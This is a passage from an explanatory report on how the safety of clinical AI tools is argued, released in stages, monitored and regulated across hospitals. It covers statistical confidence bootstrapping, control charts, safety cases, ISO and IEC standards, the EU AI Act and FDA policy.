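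The team also tested the system without local recalibration, by applying thresholds set on each of five document collections to the other four, where the guarantee no longer held. The average share of omissions missed stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of the 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had left a margin below the limit, since the system missed only 2% to 10% of omissions on the collections used to set them.

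That result is encouraging, but the collections differed in the type of document, such as radiology reports and discharge summaries, and the team didn't compare hospitals. The margin also meant more reading for doctors, because the system highlighted 62% to 72% of all the sentences in the longer records. A similar control for invented statements was less robust. When the team calibrated it on short discharge records and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of the summaries contained an invented statement that the control hadn't flagged, above the same 15% limit.

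Changing one setting alone can break the guarantee, even on familiar documents. When the team calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated threshold for the other score, the share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. A hospital might make this kind of change after doctors complain about too many highlights.

A site also has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. Bedi and colleagues used another language model to label the omissions, then asked two clinicians to label a small sample. On records of conversations between doctors and patients, the system missed 6.7% of the omissions that one clinician marked but 21% of those that the other marked, which is above the 15% limit.

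### Confidence bootstrapping

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can supply enough evidence that a self-driving car is safe, but developers need that evidence to justify large-scale use. Staged release avoids this problem by requiring the developer to justify only the next stage before each expansion.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how large the next stage can be. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. Suppose the next stage will involve k times as much use as all the stages so far, which passed without a mishap. If a faulty system had a chance x of getting through the past stages, it has a chance of x^(k+1) of getting through the past and next stages together. By Bayes' theorem,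 the probability of a mishap in the next stage is

(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / [P + (1 − P)x]

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that makes this probability highest. The worst case is a moderately unreliable system, because a very unreliable one would probably have failed already and a nearly perfect one would probably survive the next stage. With P at 0.8 and k at 3, the worst x is about 0.6 and the probability of a mishap is about 10%.

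An assessor who is 80% confident beforehand and accepts a 10% risk at each stage can allow three times as much new use as there has been so far. Bishop and colleagues give this schedule for test vehicles.

| Period | Vehicle-months so far without a mishap | Vehicle-months allowed in the next stage | Vehicles on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0 | none yet supported by road use | 1 |
| Month 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
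| Month 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Next 4.3 months | 13 | 39 | 9 |

The first month has to rely on simulation and track testing. After that, use can grow quickly. If a developer applied the same rule to hospitals and always used the full allowance, it could go from 1 hospital to 3, 12, 48, 192 and then 768 in the sixth month. The risk of a mishap over the whole release is at most 20%. The risks at each stage don't add up to 50% or more, because only a faulty system can have a mishap.

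Much of this confidence comes from the starting belief. An assessor with no prior opinion would see only a 25% chance of three times as much use passing without a mishap. The next table gives the starting belief needed for different rates of growth.

| Next stage, as a multiple of all use so far | Starting belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
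| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

A developer who can't justify a strong starting belief can still expand, but only slowly. The evidence also covers less calendar time when the number of sites is growing. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of the elapsed time, so the evidence covers a further √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. If k is 3, a year without a mishap supports one more year of growth, compared with three more years for a fleet of constant size.

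Strigini (2025) gives another reason to expand cautiously. Suppose engineers argue that a system fails once in 10 million missions, and an assessor is 90% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the system might fail once in 100 missions. The overall probability of failure per mission is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the argument is unsound. If a backup argument shows that the system would fail no more than once in 10,000 missions even if the main argument is wrong, the overall probability falls to about 1 in 100,000.

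Like the bounds from failure-free testing, this method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If the first 16 hospitals all have Siemens mammography machines, their clean record is much stronger evidence of safety at a seventeenth hospital with a Siemens machine than at one with a Philips machine. A developer can reduce this problem by including different kinds of hospital in the early stages.

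Each stage also has to last long enough for people to notice failures. CrowdStrike could probably have contained its faulty file by sending it to a few thousand computers and waiting an hour, because those computers would have crashed at once. But a missed cancer may take two years to appear, so a release in monthly stages would reach hundreds of hospitals before the first report.

Finally, the method has to count an event that a good system should almost never cause. A sepsis alarm set to catch 60% of cases misses some every week, so no hospital could complete a stage without a miss. The developer would have to count something much rarer, such as a fault that gives a whole ward the wrong scores, and track missed cases through ordinary monitoring.

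### Monitoring and detection delay

A control chart is a simple way to monitor a tool. Suppose a hospital uses a tool 2,000 times a month and accepts one harmful failure per 1,000 uses, or two a month on average. Chance alone will produce some months with three or four. If the hospital investigates any month with six or more, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. The table gives the average delay before an investigation if the true rate rises, assuming that failures occur independently and staff count them at the end of each month.

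| True failures a month | Average months until the alarm | Failures by then | Failures by then if outcomes arrive three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 19 | 31 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 11 | 29 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 80 |

A doubled failure rate can do more harm before the alarm than a tripled one, because it takes longer to detect. Lowering the limit to five failures would shorten the delay for a doubled rate from 4.7 months to 2.7, but false alarms would occur about once every 19 months. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from month to month, usually detects a modest but lasting rise sooner than a chart that uses each month's count separately.

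Unreported failures can greatly delay the alarm. If the true rate rises to six failures a month but staff notice only half of them, the average delay grows from 1.8 months to about 12, and patients suffer about 71 failures before the alarm. A hospital that knows it misses half can lower its limit to four reported failures, which cuts the delay to less than three months and still keeps false alarms more than four years apart. But it has to find out how many it misses, for instance by having doctors review a random sample of cases in which nobody reported a problem.

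Some outcomes never become known. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a safety monitor brakes and the car stays safe, nobody learns whether braking was necessary. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in simulation without the braking, but the answer then depends on the simulator. When a patient receives antibiotics after an alert and never develops sepsis, a hospital has no comparable way to check whether the patient would have developed it without them.

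Hospitals can monitor some things without waiting for outcomes, such as how often the tool raises an alert, how many images it rejects and how much its patients differ from those in its training data. The London team caught the excess recalls by Google's mammography AI this way, long before anyone could know which women would develop cancer. These early signs help detect new scanners and software changes but are much less useful for detecting concept shift.

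### When to switch the tool off

An alarm protects patients only if someone has the authority to act on it. Before release, the hospital should decide which results would require stopping the tool, who can stop it, and how staff will work without it. Otherwise the decision falls to people who have just spent months introducing the tool and may prefer to wait another month for more data.

Stopping after the first serious failure makes sense early in a staged release. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, one mishap removes all confidence in the next stage. But the rule becomes unreasonable as use grows. If one failure in 10,000 uses is acceptable, a tool that fails at that rate still has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 1,000 uses and a 50% chance in its first 7,000. A rule based on the failure rate, like the control chart, works better at that point, perhaps with an exception for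 failures so severe that a single one justifies stopping.

The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers recommending clear ownership, reporting channels and plans for retiring a tool, but little direct evidence of how organisations actually monitor, adapt and retire their tools. Even if the law requires the manufacturer to monitor a tool, a hospital can't assume that its own staff would know when to switch it off.

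### Whether local testing should replace external validation

In 2023, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a tool on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards. Drift and the differences between sites are both reasons to test this way. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for this kind of testing at each clinical site.

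*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict lung problems around surgery. Only 9 of the 59 publications reviewed tested a model at a truly separate institution. Lee and colleagues also expect hospitals to make more progress in the near term by developing or adapting models locally than by adopting finished ones widely.

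The opposing view is that a developer shouldn't offer a tool to other hospitals without outside evidence. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond where it was developed. External tests also save effort, because if a model fails at the first three outside hospitals, the next 500 may not need to spend months discovering that it fails.

Under the random-effects model, the best estimate of AUROC at a new hospital is a weighted average of its own result and the average across other hospitals. Suppose the average elsewhere is well established, real differences between hospitals have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the AI model's AUROC is about 0.75. The local result should then get roughly 38% of the weight after 20 events, 76% after 100 and 86% after 200. A large hospital can soon rely mainly on its own data, but a small one may need evidence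 from elsewhere for years, so abandoning external validation would hurt small hospitals most.

Small hospitals also have the fewest people to do the testing, so a rule that every hospital must validate every tool could force them to either skip the test or go without the tool. Going without has drawbacks too, since a hospital with no specialist on duty may have the most to gain from a good AI system.

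A shared testing service could do the analysis for many hospitals at once. The Netherlands Heart Registration, which supplied the data for the Dutch study, already collects standard records of heart procedures from hospitals across the country. The five largest hospitals in that study had about 350 deaths between them, more than enough for a joint estimate, though none had enough alone.

Pooling also speeds up monitoring. Suppose ten small hospitals each use a tool 200 times a month, with the same acceptable failure rate as before, and failures rise to three times that rate at all ten. Each hospital acts only on its own chart, which raises an alarm at two failures in a month. An alarm then takes about eight months on average, by which time the ten hospitals will have had about 49 failures. A joint chart would raise the alarm after 1.8 months and about 11 failures.

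But if the rate triples at only one of the ten hospitals, the joint chart takes about 28 months to raise an alarm, compared with eight for that hospital's own chart. A shared service would therefore need a separate chart for each hospital as well as the joint one. It would still need someone at each hospital to report failures and check that the scanner, software and thresholds are the ones the service is supposed to be testing.

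## How the remaining risk is argued and accepted

Local tests, staged release and monitoring reduce the risk from an AI tool, but some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Engineers call this the residual risk. Industries that build dangerous products have made such decisions for decades without asking for certainty. Their rules require the manufacturer to estimate the risk, reduce it and justify what is left.

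### The residual risk of a medical device

Manufacturers of medical devices follow the international standard ISO 14971. Suppose a company sells an AI tool that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. One hazard is that the tool leaves a patient with a collapsed lung at the back. The standard doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so the company first writes down its own, such as one dangerous delay in 10,000 scans.

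If the company then estimates one dangerous delay in 2,000 scans, it has to reduce the risk. It should try to change the design first, then add protection, such as a rule that a radiologist opens every scan within an hour. Warnings to users are the last resort. The company then estimates the risk again. Suppose the one-hour rule brings it down to 1 in 8,000 and no further reduction is practicable. The company can still accept the remaining risk if it shows that the tool's medical benefits outweigh that risk. It also has to judge all the residual risks together, because many small ones can add up. After the tool is on sale, it has to keep collecting information.

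The estimate depends on where the company tested the tool, and the one-hour rule protects patients only if the hospital has the staff to follow it. A small hospital with no radiologist at night can't, so its night-time risk could be close to the original 1 in 2,000.

### Targets with numbers attached

Some industries do set numerical limits. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares them with the levels used for cars and aircraft. The limits per use apply to functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and the limits per hour apply to functions that work continuously. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed for 95% frequentist confidence, calculated with the earlier formula.

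| Level | Failures per use, at most | Failure-free uses needed | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Civil aviation limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. A catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10 million, a major one less than once in 100,000 and a minor one less than once in 1,000. Even the limit for minor failures is demanding for a system that makes many decisions. Lohn calculates that an image classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours, if every wrong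 answer counted as a failure.

Engineers don't try to demonstrate the strictest levels by testing, because they can't. Lohn quotes a warning in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, that nobody can quantify software errors the way they can random hardware failures. The target instead determines how strict the development process has to be. For the most critical aircraft software, for example, testers must show that each condition in the code can change the decision it belongs to. Regulators accept this work as grounds for confidence partly because software developed this way has a long record in service. A neural network's behaviour comes from its learned weights, so checking the conditions in its code reveals very little about how it will behave.

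The targets apply to a whole safety function, so engineers can meet a strict one by combining less reliable parts. Under the car industry's standard, two components built to level B can together meet the strictest level, D, if they are independent. Two AI models that make many of the same mistakes wouldn't qualify because they aren't independent.

A car component's level also depends on how often drivers meet the dangerous situation. According to Lohn's summary of the standard, a life-threatening fault that is hard to control gets level D if the situation is common but only level A if it is very rare. Ice is common in a Boston winter and very rare in Phoenix, so an engineer who considered only Phoenix could follow the standard correctly and still choose a level much too low for Boston.

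### No worse than what it replaces

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. Society has already put up with the old system, so nobody has to decide how many deaths are tolerable. People reason the same way when they defend a self-driving car as no more dangerous than a human driver.

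At a new site, the assessor has to know how well the existing system works there, as well as how well the new one will work. Suppose an AI tool would replace doctors' judgement at two hospitals of the same size, one with specialists and one without. Doctors miss 5 dangerous cases per 1,000 patients at the first and 15 at the second, while the tool misses 8 at both. The tool passes overall because it reduces the average from 10 to 8, but it would make care much better at the hospital without specialists and worse at the one with them.

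The American rule for most moderate-risk medical devices is *substantial equivalence*. The manufacturer must show the FDA that its device has the same intended use as one already on the market, called the predicate, and is as safe and effective. Any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety.

The FDA is comparing two devices here, not one device's performance at two hospitals. Two AI models that do equally well on scans from three hospitals will do equally well at a fourth only if the move affects both in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly identical test results could behave quite differently on images from an unfamiliar camera. Small losses can also accumulate, because a new device can become the predicate for a later one. If each generation could catch two percentage points fewer cases than the last and still count as equivalent,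 the detection rate could fall from 90% to 80% after five generations.

At least one device that uses a language model has come through this route, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath and a clinician supervises. This arrangement resembles the verified guards described earlier, and the FDA has to take much less on trust.

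### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. A good one also records *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the reasoning if true. If the evidence is 10,000 uses without a reported failure, one defeater is that staff may have missed some failures. Somebody then has to answer the doubt with more evidence or openly accept it as part of the residual risk.

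Doubts about a safety case matter because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

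UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate. The developer must choose and defend its own criteria. It must also attach measurements, called *safety performance indicators*, to the claims in the case and keep taking them after release. Suppose the case includes a claim that the car stops correctly for at least 9,999 in 10,000 school buses. If the fleet does worse, the claim is false and the developer must fix the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

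An indicator like this might have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault before the media did, but probably not if the fleet's own software had to detect the mistakes.

AI developers may release new versions every week, which is too often for anyone to rewrite a long safety case by hand. Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes one that software keeps up to date. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record containing the property tested, the measure, the score, the test conditions, a link to the evidence and a digital fingerprint of the exact model. When developers change or combine models, fixed rules determine what happens to the old records, and the software blocks a release that lacks the required evidence.

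The fingerprint would be useful for tools that hospitals tune themselves, because a tuned copy would no longer match the developer's evidence. The rules for combining evidence seem less reliable. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 form a voting group, and Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative score for the pair, but this could be too high. Suppose each score is the share of cases a model gets right, and the pair is right only when both models are. If the models fail on different cases, the pair scores only 0.4. The software also can't check a condition nobody thought to record, such as the make of scanner.

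### A safety case for a tool in many hospitals

Suppose the developer of a sepsis alarm wants to claim that, at every hospital that buys it, no more than 2 in 1,000 eligible patients will suffer a dangerous delay in treatment. A much simplified case for that claim might look like this.

| Step | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The case counts the right harm. | Doctors from several hospitals agreed on what a dangerous delay is. | Hospitals date the start of sepsis differently. |
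| 2. The rate was within the limit at 59 hospitals chosen at random from the buyers. | Each hospital tested the alarm on its own patients. | Staff may have missed some delays, and small hospitals had few cases. |
| 3. The rate will be within the limit at the next hospital. (UNTESTED SITE) | The results from step 2, and a comparison of the new hospital's patients and equipment with those of the 59. | The new hospital may differ in a way that nobody measured. |
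| 4. If the rate is too high, the hospital will find out and switch the alarm off in time. | A silent trial, monthly monitoring and a named person with authority to stop. | A small hospital may wait years for enough cases. |

Even if the results from the 59 hospitals are completely accurate, they support only 95% frequentist confidence that no more than 5% of the buyers exceed the limit. They can't support a claim about every hospital, so the developer has to either weaken the claim or test at every hospital. With 500 buyers, the weaker claim allows up to 25 hospitals to exceed the limit, and nobody would know which ones.

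Step 4 is meant to protect those 25, so the doubt recorded about it deserves the most attention. If the hospitals that can't detect a problem are also the ones least like the 59, steps 3 and 4 could fail together. Once a hospital has enough results of its own, it can use them instead of the prediction in step 3.

### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act follows much the same logic as ISO 14971. The provider of a high-risk system has to reduce its risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit. Before release, the provider has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. Under Article 10, the system's data have to reflect the setting where people will use it, including the location.

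Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 9 requires it to feed those data back into the risk assessment. Article 26 requires a hospital to monitor the system and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act therefore treats the judgement before release as provisional, but it does not specify how many sites that judgement should be based on.

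These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Medical devices already have to meet their own EU rules, which include monitoring after sale.

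### Changes that American regulators approve in advance

A manufacturer in the United States normally needs new FDA permission before significantly changing a device. This rule suits a pacemaker better than a model its developer retrains every few months. The manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

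A plan can cover local tuning as well as updates for every customer. But the FDA approves the plan's test procedure before anyone has seen the results. If the procedure checks each new version on the same stored scans from three hospitals, a version could pass while doing worse at every other hospital.

When a device is built on another company's language model, that company may change the model without the device maker's involvement. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device.

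### How much evidence can wait until after release

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the manufacturer monitors it more closely once it is on the market. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Any formal rules could be years away.

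The FDA's outline for testing before release is based on how doctors qualify. Nobody can test every possible input to a device that accepts any question, just as nobody examines a doctor on every case they might meet. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks for skills such as recognising emergencies and staying within its role. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, from old patient records and silent trials up to a full clinical study. The FDA would want more evidence for a device that acts more independently or whose mistakes could be more serious. For example, a device that prescribes antibiotics without a doctor for a confirmed throat infection would need less evidence than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

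Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has offered in earlier guidance to trade evidence before release for evidence afterwards, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the paper skips the earlier question of how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Without that specification, the manufacturer has no basis for setting a pass mark.

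The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. It wants manufacturers to test their products on specific tasks instead of general "competency". It also wants requirements to rise smoothly with risk, so that companies don't design products to fall just inside an easier category. ATA Action, a telehealth group, wants manufacturers held accountable and supports change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

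Who should do the monitoring was already in dispute. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in real use, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association wanted oversight to concentrate on higher-risk devices and asked the FDA to address the lack of resources for monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. If manufacturers resist new duties and hospitals lack the resources to do the work, closer monitoring may be weaker than the tests it is supposed to replace.

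Innolitics makes the most direct case for gathering evidence after release instead of before. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics helps companies get devices cleared, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but part of its argument is statistically sound, because studying more patients at the same few test hospitals reveals almost nothing about how a device will perform at the next hospital.

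Waiting also harms people, although nobody can identify them. Suppose 500 hospitals each treat 2,000 patients a year, and 10 in every 1,000 come to serious harm under current care. A new tool is equally likely to lower that rate to 6 or raise it to 14. The hospitals could all adopt it now, or ten of them could test it for a year while the rest wait. The table compares these options over two years, assuming that the hospitals are alike, that the test result is correct and that everyone stops using a harmful tool once its effect is known.

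| | All hospitals adopt it now | Ten hospitals test it first |
|---|---|---|
| If the tool is good | 8,000 fewer patients harmed | 4,080 fewer |
| If it is bad, and monitoring detects this after three months | 1,000 more | 80 more |
| Expected result | 3,500 fewer | 2,000 fewer |

Immediate adoption does better here, but only because monitoring detects a bad tool quickly. If detection took a year, the two policies would do equally well. If nobody detected the bad tool within the two years, immediate adoption would have no expected benefit. Less testing before release is therefore easiest to justify for tools whose failures show up within days, and hardest for something like cancer screening. A staged release would often do better than either policy.

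Testing first also lets investigators compare patients treated with the tool and without it at the same time. That comparison is no longer possible once every hospital has the tool. If harm then rises from 10 to 14 in 1,000, investigators have to work out whether the tool, sicker patients or a shortage of nurses caused the increase.

The United States is only now building a national system to monitor how AI devices perform in use. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract for the monitoring. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports. The FDA lists more than 1,600 authorised AI devices, so many will probably be used by few or none of these hospitals. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better at noticing failures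 than those that don't.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers not to assume that evidence from one population applies to another. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used, much as food companies print nutrition labels. He also wants hospitals to ask whether a device's other users resemble them. He doubts that requiring human review gives much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. ECRI has begun collecting reports of AI failures through its existing network. It is recruiting hospitals for the new system until March 2027, so a full year of their data will probably not be available before 2028.
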